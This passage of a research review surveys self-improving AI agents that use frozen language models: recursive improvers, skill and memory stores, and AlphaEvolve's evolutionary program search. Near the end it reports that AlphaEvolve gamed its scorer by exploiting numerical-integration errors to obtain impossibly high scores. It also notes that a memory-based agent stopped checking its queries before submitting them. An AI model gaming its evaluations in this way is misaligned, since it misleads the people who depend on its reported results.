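The experiment that Weng cites as evidence that the model matters most comes from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). Its improver is a program, I, that takes a solution s, a function u that scores solutions, and a language model L. It returns a new solution, I(u, s, L), which should score higher. The first version asks the model for several improvements and returns the one with the best score.

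To score an improver, they run it on a set D of tasks and average the scores of the solutions it returns:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

They call this the meta-utility. An improver is also a piece of text with a score, so it can work on its own code as it would on any other solution. Each version produces the next:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main task was a puzzle with ten-bit strings. Each puzzle has a hidden subset of the positions, and each string's label records whether the number of ones in those positions is odd, though some labels are wrong. A solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. Zelikman and colleagues scored each improver on 50 fresh puzzles.

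With GPT-4, the first improver scored 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, the first improver scored 65%, and the average fell. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed methods such as replacing random strings in the code, which did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. With Mixtral, an open model, the score fell more slowly because most of the edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

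One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. On 3SAT, a logic problem, it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original. The gain was much smaller on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, where it scored 22.1%, compared with 20.6%.

Many of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote use standard search methods, such as keeping the best few solutions and trying to improve each. Some of the gain probably comes from making more calls to the model. A simple hand-written improver that kept building on its best answer until it used up its allowance scored 64%, three points above the first version.

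Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that gets better at the puzzle does not necessarily get better at improving itself. The meta-utility measures only how good it is at the puzzle.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, which makes sense only if they tend to have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent's runs, it was 0.44 and 0.27.

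Noise may account for part of this mismatch. Each score comes from a small number of tasks, and an agent with many descendants is more likely to have one that scores well by luck.

Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. They estimate it by pooling the clade's results so far:

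estimate = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 12 and 9 out of 30 tasks each. Agent B solves 24 of 60, but its children solve 18 and 17 out of 30 each. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 51/120, or 43%, for A and 59/120, or 49%, for B. The search will therefore tend to edit B next, even though A itself scored higher.

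After Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant, this estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with that descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.87, so the estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. Wang and colleagues compared it with the two older systems, giving each the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 test attempts.

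| Search | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine more clearly saves processor time. It used 2.4 times less than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 6.9 times less on Polyglot, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel.

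A longer run, with 8,000 test attempts on all of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. That beat the best human-built agent with the same model on the benchmark's public leaderboard. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the agent scored 40.1% against 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-built agent, a difference of one task. So a search that starts from a bare agent can at least match good human-built agents.

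Clade metaproductivity is useful for deciding where to search, but it doesn't isolate how good an agent is at making improvements. If an agent solves 60% of tasks and all its children are exact copies, its estimated metaproductivity is 60%, although it has improved nothing. An agent that solves 30% and has children that solve 45% gets a lower estimate, despite being better at making improvements.

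### Putting the improver inside the program it edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the prompt that asks o1 what to change, so part of its self-improvement process is fixed. It also relies on its benchmarks testing the skills needed to edit an agent. If the benchmark tested poetry writing, an agent that scored higher wouldn't necessarily be better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a task agent and an improver in one program, and let the improver rewrite all of it, including itself. The model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parent versions stayed fixed. The initial task agent called a model once and returned the response. The initial improver had a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier versions and an instruction to change any part of the code.

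The main runs lasted 100 iterations and covered two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Improver fixed at its first version | 0.000 | 0.213 |
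| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these jobs by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.71 may come from fixing the format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver. Its self-editing improver seems to have replaced the human adaptation, though its lead over the human-adapted system wasn't statistically significant.

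Over the runs, the improvers added tools for their own work and began to record scores across versions, keep notes on failures and analyse past results before making changes. In one case, the improver's checks showed that the agent was accepting 99% of papers and getting only 49% of decisions right. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

### Giving the improver an unfamiliar task

To measure an improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M starts with a task agent A and makes up to k new agents from A and its descendants. A validation set picks the best one, and a separate test set scores it:

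imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

M stays fixed throughout, so it can't score well by improving itself during the test.

Another test measured imp@50, the gain after 50 iterations, on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems on a four-level scale. The original improver had a median gain of 0.0, while improvers from the earlier runs, which had never worked on mathematics, had a median of 0.630.

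That result alone doesn't show that the improver was responsible, because the earlier runs had also changed the task agent. So Zhang and colleagues transferred the improver and the task agent separately, each time undoing all the edits to the other.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
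| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The evolved improver produced nearly all of the gain by itself. This result is the best evidence so far that an agent with a frozen model can get better at improving agents, and that the skill carries over to an unfamiliar task.

The gain is less impressive than its size suggests. Of the 20 runs in the table, 9 gained 0.19 or less, 11 gained 0.54 or more, and none fell in between. This suggests one large obstacle that a run either overcomes or doesn't. The obstacle is probably the output format, since the starting agent scored zero on this job for the same reason as before. An improver that reads past results before editing should find such a fault quickly, which is a real skill, but an agent's output format needs fixing only once.

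### A head start that mostly disappears

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether gains build up from one run to the next. They ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the improver free to keep editing itself. Runs that began with agents from the earlier jobs reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

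The transferred improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without editing themselves. Another 150 iterations, with self-editing allowed, ended only 0.01 higher. The evolved improver therefore saved a lot of time but hardly raised the final score. *MetaShare* (2026) found something similar with a system that shares lessons between several improvers. The system matched or exceeded the final quality of Hyperagents in all five test areas and needed far fewer generations.

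Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never change. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The system can still improve on some human work. Starting from a published, human-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. It did less well at designing its own search. When Zhang and colleagues let it rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice, its average score rose from 0.428 to 0.491, compared with 0.532 for their hand-written rule. The differences among these three scores were not statistically significant.

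*RecurSciBench* (2026) reported less favourable results from a separate test on scientific tasks. It ran 24 agents evolved by four self-improving systems on 20 held-out tasks. Half did worse overall than the agents they started from, and only two of the six from Hyperagents did better. This tested the agents rather than their improvers, but an improver isn't much use if its improvements don't carry over to new tasks.

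### From one better improver to acceleration

Researchers usually test whether an improver has improved by comparing a run in which it can change with one in which it can't. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench when its improver was held fixed. In *SelfSearch* (2026), the drop was only 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, and in one line of GPT agents the fixed improver did slightly better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the two runs soon contain different agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point.

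*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) directly compares its original improver with a rewritten one, using the same system and the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, about 1.5 times as much. The system improves its data as well as its harness, so some of these gains may come from changes to model weights.

Even a clean result of this kind covers only two generations of improver. Suppose four successive improvers each start from the same agent with the same budget and gain the following numbers of points.

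| | First improver | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves once | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps improving, but less each time | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Improves by half each time | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first two improvers gives the same result in all three cases. In the second case, each increase in the gains is half the previous one, and the gains never reach 8 points. The improver keeps getting better without slowing only in the third case.

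An agent that gets better at improving itself might still level off, because each improver starts from the agent its predecessor left behind, with the easy fixes already made. If each improver is 1.5 times as good as the last but the next fixes are twice as hard to find, r, the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's, is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the gains shrink. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, rewriting the improver raised the average gain per round over the second to fifth rounds from 2.5 to 3.8 points, but the paper describes the benefit as a later plateau and a higher ceiling.

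Evidence of acceleration would require each new improver to produce a better one, without the gains getting smaller. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a similar condition, that successive inherited changes must improve later adaptation. STOP comes closest to testing this, because it scores every improver from the same starting solutions. But its GPT-4 curve covers only a few rounds, and the score is capped at 100%, so it can't distinguish a trend from a one-off jump.

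The comparison must also hold resource use equal. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends plotting held-out gains against test attempts, tokens and computing time. Hyperagents counts iterations, and an evolved improver can make more model calls in each one, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Ren and colleagues argue for a cumulative budget, which would also include the resources used to develop the improver in earlier runs.

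Mathematics grading would probably be a poor choice for testing later generations, because scores already level off at around 0.64. The test looks feasible on a task with more room to improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 50 iterations on mathematics grading use about 22 million tokens. At that rate, testing four generations of improver five times each would take about 440 million tokens, roughly five times as many as one of their original 100-iteration runs.

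## Stored skills, notes and lessons as learning without retraining

An agent that edits its own scaffold often has no further use for its task logs afterwards. Other systems save experience from their tasks without changing the code. The two approaches overlap because evolved scaffolds often include a memory file. In the harness that Lin and colleagues evolved, this file was the most useful single part. But a store of experience can grow with every task, so it might keep helping after the obvious fixes to the code have run out.

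After fixing the leap-day bug, for example, a coding agent could save any of these:

- An executable skill, such as a script that runs the library's weekday function on a list of awkward dates.
- A record of the episode, with every command, result and edit that led to the fix.
- A written lesson, such as "date bugs in this library often affect century years, so test 1900 and 2000 as well".

To save an episode, an agent only has to copy the log. A skill takes more work to write, but the agent can run it to check that it works. To write a lesson, a model has to decide what mattered, and wrong lessons are hard to tell from right ones.

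The software usually finds old material by comparing the description of the new task with those of past tasks. It compares them using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then adds the best matches to the context, the text the model reads before it responds. For skills, the context often includes only their names and short descriptions, and the agent loads the full skill if it decides to use it. Some systems don't search. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) describes Dynamic Cheatsheet as keeping one file of lessons from all past tasks and using it for every new one.

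Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that work and reuses them in later programs. Reflexion (2023) has an agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read the note before retrying the task, so part of its gain may come simply from retrying. Later systems combine code and text. *Metis* (2026) finds that text takes few resources to produce and carries over well to new settings, so its system saves most experience as text and turns only selected notes into code.

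### How ReasoningBank and ACE write their lessons

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges, without seeing the correct answer, whether each attempt succeeded. It then writes several lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The system adds these lessons to the store and never edits or merges old ones. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

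They tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum.

| Model | No memory | Past attempts stored whole | Stored routines | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Agents using ReasoningBank scored 5 to 8 points higher than an agent without memory and needed fewer steps. Their scores rose another 2 to 3 points when they attempted each task five times and wrote lessons by comparing the attempts, but each task cost much more.

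Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, instead keep all lessons in one long playbook. (They are not the Zhang and Hu of the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Their system, ACE, divides the playbook into short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. One frozen model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
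2. The reflector reads the log and works out what went right or wrong.
3. The curator turns these findings into new entries.

Ordinary code then merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Because the model never rewrites the whole playbook, it can't accidentally lose an old entry by summarising it.

On AppWorld, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without memory. Filling its context with worked examples raised this to 46.0%. ACE, learning only from the results of running the agent's code, improved on the original score by up to 17.1 points.

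These systems suggest that lessons are better than raw records, but other results conflict with this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that keeping the recent history in context beat several purpose-built memory systems on *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which uses recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The type of task may explain some of the conflict. In *Memory Tax* (2026), a small model sometimes did better on web tasks with lessons than with whole past attempts, but several systems that distil experience did worse than plain retrieval when the tasks depended on tools.

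### The gain as experience accumulates

An average over a whole benchmark doesn't show whether the five-hundredth task benefits more than the fiftieth. Papers that vary the amount of experience usually find that the first part helps most. In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), a fairly small initial memory provided most of the gain, and enlarging it added less and less.

If the agent keeps everything, the gain can reverse. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that success rose as such a store grew, then levelled off and fell. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents that kept accumulating experience without consolidating it eventually did worse than agents with no memory.

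*Memory as Belief* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a system that learns from experience which of its memories are useful. Its lead over an agent without memory generally grew as it worked through a stream of tasks, while other memory systems sometimes did worse than that agent. The later tasks may have differed in difficulty, a limitation noted in the paper, but the result suggests that selecting memories better can at least delay a plateau.

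Cognizant, an IT company, reports the steepest rise in *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). Agents managed a simulated amusement park for 100 days per episode, and software rewrote their strategy documents between episodes. Their reward rose nearly 40-fold, from 12,121 in the first episode to 483,019 in the seventh. But the park reinvests its profits, so small improvements compound. An extra 4% of growth a day would multiply the final result about 50-fold over 100 days. The result also comes from one run, and Cognizant was reporting on its own product.

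A controlled experiment helps explain why the gain might level off. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, streams of related tasks and kept its past attempts in context. On AppWorld, the agent soon rarely looked up how the apps worked, because its stored attempts contained the right commands. Once it no longer needs to look anything up, more examples of the same commands can't save it further effort.

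Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested whether an agent with a full store should stop saving attempts or replace the oldest ones. When the store held only successful attempts, stopping averaged 49.4% and replacement 47.9%. When it could also hold failures, replacement did better, at 46.3% against 43.5%. Newer experience therefore had no consistent advantage over earlier experience, although the longest stream had only 44 tasks.

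A software fault can also look like a plateau. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second round of improvements to an agent's memory added to the gains of the first. In another run, a later version of the memory did no better than the starting one, but the logs showed that the agent had not opened the later version on any of the 86 test tasks.

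### Why a growing store stops paying

A stored item helps only if it is relevant and the agent finds it and uses it correctly. A bigger store is more likely to contain something relevant, but finding it gets harder. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill from a list. They were right over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. At those rates, if 20 skills covered 30% of an agent's tasks and 200 covered 80%, the agent would get the right skill for 27% of its tasks with the small library and 16% with the large one.

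The size of the drop is uncertain. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a much smaller drop for what appears to be the same study, with 64% accuracy at 256 skills. It also reports that sorting skills into a hierarchy lets libraries grow larger before accuracy falls.

Agents with stored skills often don't use any of them. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that most of the drop in performance came between one skill and ten. With the larger libraries, the agent usually failed by calling no skill rather than by choosing the wrong one. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then did something further in only 3.2% of the runs that *SkillCore* (2026) collected.

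Stored items also go out of date. *SkillOps* (2026) simulated a neglected library that grew from 200 skills to 2,000 while the share of faulty or redundant ones rose from 15% to 90%. A system that maintained its library succeeded on 80.5% of tasks at the largest size, over 31 percentage points more than the next best system. Because the library's size and its share of faulty or redundant skills increased together, the experiment can't show how much harm came from size alone.

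A wrong lesson can persist because it affects the evidence an agent collects later. An agent that wrongly concludes that a search tool is broken will stop using it, so its later logs will contain no evidence that the tool works. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this kind of loop, in which a faulty rule shapes later attempts and the agent derives the same rule from them again. One safeguard is to test each revision before keeping it, as the system in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does with its skills.

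Rewriting notes can destroy useful details. In one run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the agent had 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This case led Zhang and colleagues to design ACE to store its notes as separate entries.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested which part of updating notes makes an agent perform worse. The agent scored 43.2 when the model could rewrite its old notes, and 64.0 when the model could add and delete notes but not rewrite them. The score was 70.0 when the model could only add notes and couldn't see the earlier ones while writing. It dropped to 50.0 when the model could see them, so old notes also seem to distort new ones.

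Still, an agent with little memory may have to rewrite its notes. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a strict memory limit recalled 14% of the tested material without rewriting its notes and 76% with rewriting.

If the agent doesn't condense its store, it has to load everything or search. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) found that loading every skill used an average of 1.93 million tokens with 500 skills and 5.84 million with 2,000. A similarity search used between about 1.1 and 1.2 million, but it can miss what the agent needs. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average reward was 19.3% with similarity search, 25.0% with every skill loaded, and 31.0% with a search that also followed the links between skills.

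A model can have the right text in context and still misapply or ignore it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills, for example by following it mechanically when a condition no longer held. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) studied 722 cases in which a system knew a user's preference but didn't act on it. Even with the relevant conversation in context, the model often failed to work out the preference, and sometimes failed to apply one that was stated outright.

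Strong models may have less to gain from stored experience. *REM* (2026) tested the same memory on five coding models. The three weaker models gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points, but both stronger models got worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. The paper suggests that the notes displaced reasoning that would have found the bug. Each model had only one run in this comparison, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the result suggests that stored notes may not stay useful when a better model replaces the current one.

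### Whether a growing store counts as continual learning

Continual learning means improving through experience without losing earlier abilities. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with a frozen model can do it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to memories and skills as learning, just like updates to weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning should centre on memory, because repeated fine-tuning is expensive, can damage general abilities and is hard to undo.

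Supporters of growing skill libraries expect them to cover more and more tasks. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent that began with 5 skills had 41 after learning on GAIA and 235 after learning on a broader set of academic questions. The paper argues that as the library grows, a new task is more likely to be close to a stored skill, and the performance gap narrows. This is a good reason to expect improvement, but not unlimited improvement, because once most tasks have a close match, another skill adds little unless the tasks keep changing.

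*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent that stores skills and lessons without retraining has only acquired better notes. When Voyager combines its stored programs in a new way, for example, it relies on the same frozen model it started with. The paper accepts that stored skills can generalise, but only while the agent has access to them.

The dispute is partly about whether to call the gains from stored notes learning, but the two sides should also predict different experimental results. If a store only supplies facts and routines, it should help most when tasks share details, such as command names, and do little to improve the agent's judgement about when to trust those details. *Memory as Belief* complicates this prediction because its system gets better at choosing memories. However, the improvement is in the software that selects the memories,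 and the model still has to apply what it reads.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested whether one model could use another's memory on banking customer-service tasks that neither could solve unaided, and found that the memory transferred. A memory store can evidently contain something that both models lack, and neither needs retraining to use it.

### The same experience in context and in weights

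Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison of memory and fine-tuning. In each of four environments, their agent worked through a stream of 21 to 44 tasks in five different orders. It attempted each task 16 times and was scored on those attempts before it could learn from them. It could then keep the attempts in context, train on them with GRPO, or do both. For memory, the table uses the version that stored successful attempts until it was full.

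| Environment | Neither | GRPO only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one Python library (SWE-bench Verified) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File tasks in AppWorld | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Fixing queries for one database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

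Keeping past attempts in context added 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training the weights with GRPO. Doing both was only 2.2 points better than context alone, which could be noise, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules for managing the stored attempts. Another training method, SDPO, lowered the average when used alone, so the result depends on the training method as well as on whether experience goes into the context or the weights.

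These conditions suit memory because the tasks in each stream share an environment, so the agent can immediately use information from old attempts, while training on a few dozen tasks gives the weights little time to adapt. GRPO also trained only a small adapter. It slightly outperformed context in the longest stream, the 44 database tasks, but four environments are too few to tell whether the stream's length was the reason.

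*Externalise the Memory* (2026) also supports keeping experience in context. The researchers gave an embodied agent its past experience either as retrieved text or by distilling it into the weights. With the weights held the same, adding retrieval raised success by 34 points. The researchers had not preregistered that comparison, but in the one they had, retrieval won by 23 points. However, Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a study in which updating the weights beat keeping experience in context on an adversarial instruction-following task.

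A single prompt or playbook can also lose old skills. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved the finance score quickly but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE had the same problem to a lesser degree. Only SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished all three stages at or above its starting scores. The prompt methods carried one text from stage to stage, so the experiment is weaker evidence about systems that save separate notes for each subject and retrieve them when needed.

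SDFT did worse when facts changed. As the same model learned from monthly changes to Wikipedia, its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the new facts better than any other method, and its score on unchanged facts fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26. *Route to Remember* (2026) found a related weakness in training facts about users into a model. The model remembered recent facts well but forgot older ones, and it couldn't tell when it had never been given a fact, so the paper checks the model's answers against a text store.

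The database tasks in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment give the best evidence on whether an agent with a store learns to use its experience well. With past attempts in context, the agent increasingly submitted its corrected query without first running any query on the database. It had learned how the database worked but had stopped checking its answers. When the researchers added GRPO, the agent began testing its queries again. In the other three environments, the agent with GRPO checked its work more often while still skipping lookups it no longer needed.

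## Evolutionary program search with a fixed model

The best evidence against an early plateau comes from systems in which a frozen model proposes programs and an exact evaluator scores them. In 2025, one such system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply small matrices that beat a record from 1969. These systems mostly rewrite a solution to a problem and leave their own scaffold unchanged, so in Schmid's terms only the answer improves. But they show how much a frozen model can find when the evaluator makes very few mistakes.

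### How AlphaEvolve searches

FunSearch (2023), from Google DeepMind, established the method. It prompted a small language model to write new versions of a short Python function, ran each version, and used the better ones as examples in later prompts. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

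1. Pick a parent program from a database of programs it has already scored, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or papers.
3. Have a model propose edits to the parent. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.
4. Run the edited program and score it, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
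5. Add the program and its score to the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also preserves variety, partly by keeping several populations that evolve separately. The model replaces the handwritten rules that older evolutionary methods used to alter programs.

On many mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search routine rather than the answer. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. One slow call to the model can therefore produce a routine that quickly searches millions of candidates. Routines that make large changes tend to do best early on, with those that fine-tune a good answer doing better later.

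FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with stronger models, but it also puts much more information in its prompts, so the model isn't the only reason for the difference.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the grid, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

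Each multiplication in such a method takes the product of a weighted sum of entries from one matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the other. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. A method is therefore a table of weights, and a computer can check it exactly with algebra.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. They scored each new version on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on the share of random starts that reached that number. The number of multiplications seldom changes, so the share of successful starts indicates whether the search is getting closer.

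Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise, replaced the optimiser and penalised weights that weren't close to a multiple of 0.5. The resulting program found a method with 48 multiplications. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, which take five levels of blocks, the new method needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer. The practical saving is smaller or absent for matrices of real numbers, because the new method uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply.

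AlphaEvolve lowered the record number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For 3×3 matrices it only matched the record of 23. Nobody knows the true minimum even for that size, so 23 might be the best possible or just the best anyone has found.

### What the model and the search contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts switched off on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They plotted the score against the share of the computing budget used, averaging three runs. Results were clearly worse on both tasks when the model always edited the same starting program and so couldn't build on earlier finds. Results on matrix multiplication were also worse with only a small model.

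In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared a strong model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much per token. One test problem asks for a function whose overlap with a mirrored copy of itself has the lowest possible peak. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls on this problem, but it could beat the published record for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about finite grids, only the stronger model found the most elaborate constructions.

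Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model adds useful variety.

### Savings in Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve also improved software that Google runs constantly. One task was deciding which machine in a data centre should get the next job. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring machines:

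priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 2 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3.25, and one with 4 processors and 4 GB free scores −3. The job goes to the second machine, where it uses the same share of both resources. Before deploying the rule, Novikov and colleagues checked it on data that the search hadn't used. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

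AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that runs on an AI chip. This one became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and the work took days instead of months. If 23% faster means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it previously took about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of the training software.

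Some other gains were larger. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for running a trained model by 32%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though Google's standard design tools later detected them independently.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team took a day or two despite not being experts in many of the fields.

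The 36 matches don't necessarily indicate a limit of the model, because some of the existing results are probably already optimal. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when small improvements to an answer produce small improvements in its score. It excels at combining standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to put together, but the researchers think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

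Evolutionary program search is also limited to finding examples. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one, one more than the previous record. Mathematicians have proved that no arrangement can have more than 868. A search could find a larger arrangement, but lowering the limit of 868 requires a proof, so the search can't show how far 593 is from the maximum.

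One of the failures occurred on the first problem the team tried. AlphaEvolve kept proposing very irregular functions that received impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the scorer's numerical integration. The team says it would now allow only simple step functions, which can be scored exactly and had worked well on similar problems.

### When a stalled search starts again

A search on a single problem usually stalls, and this can have several causes. One problem in the study is to find how closely a function's convolution with itself (its overlap with a shifted mirror image) can resemble a flat-topped block. The score can't exceed 1.

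| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 0.8892 |
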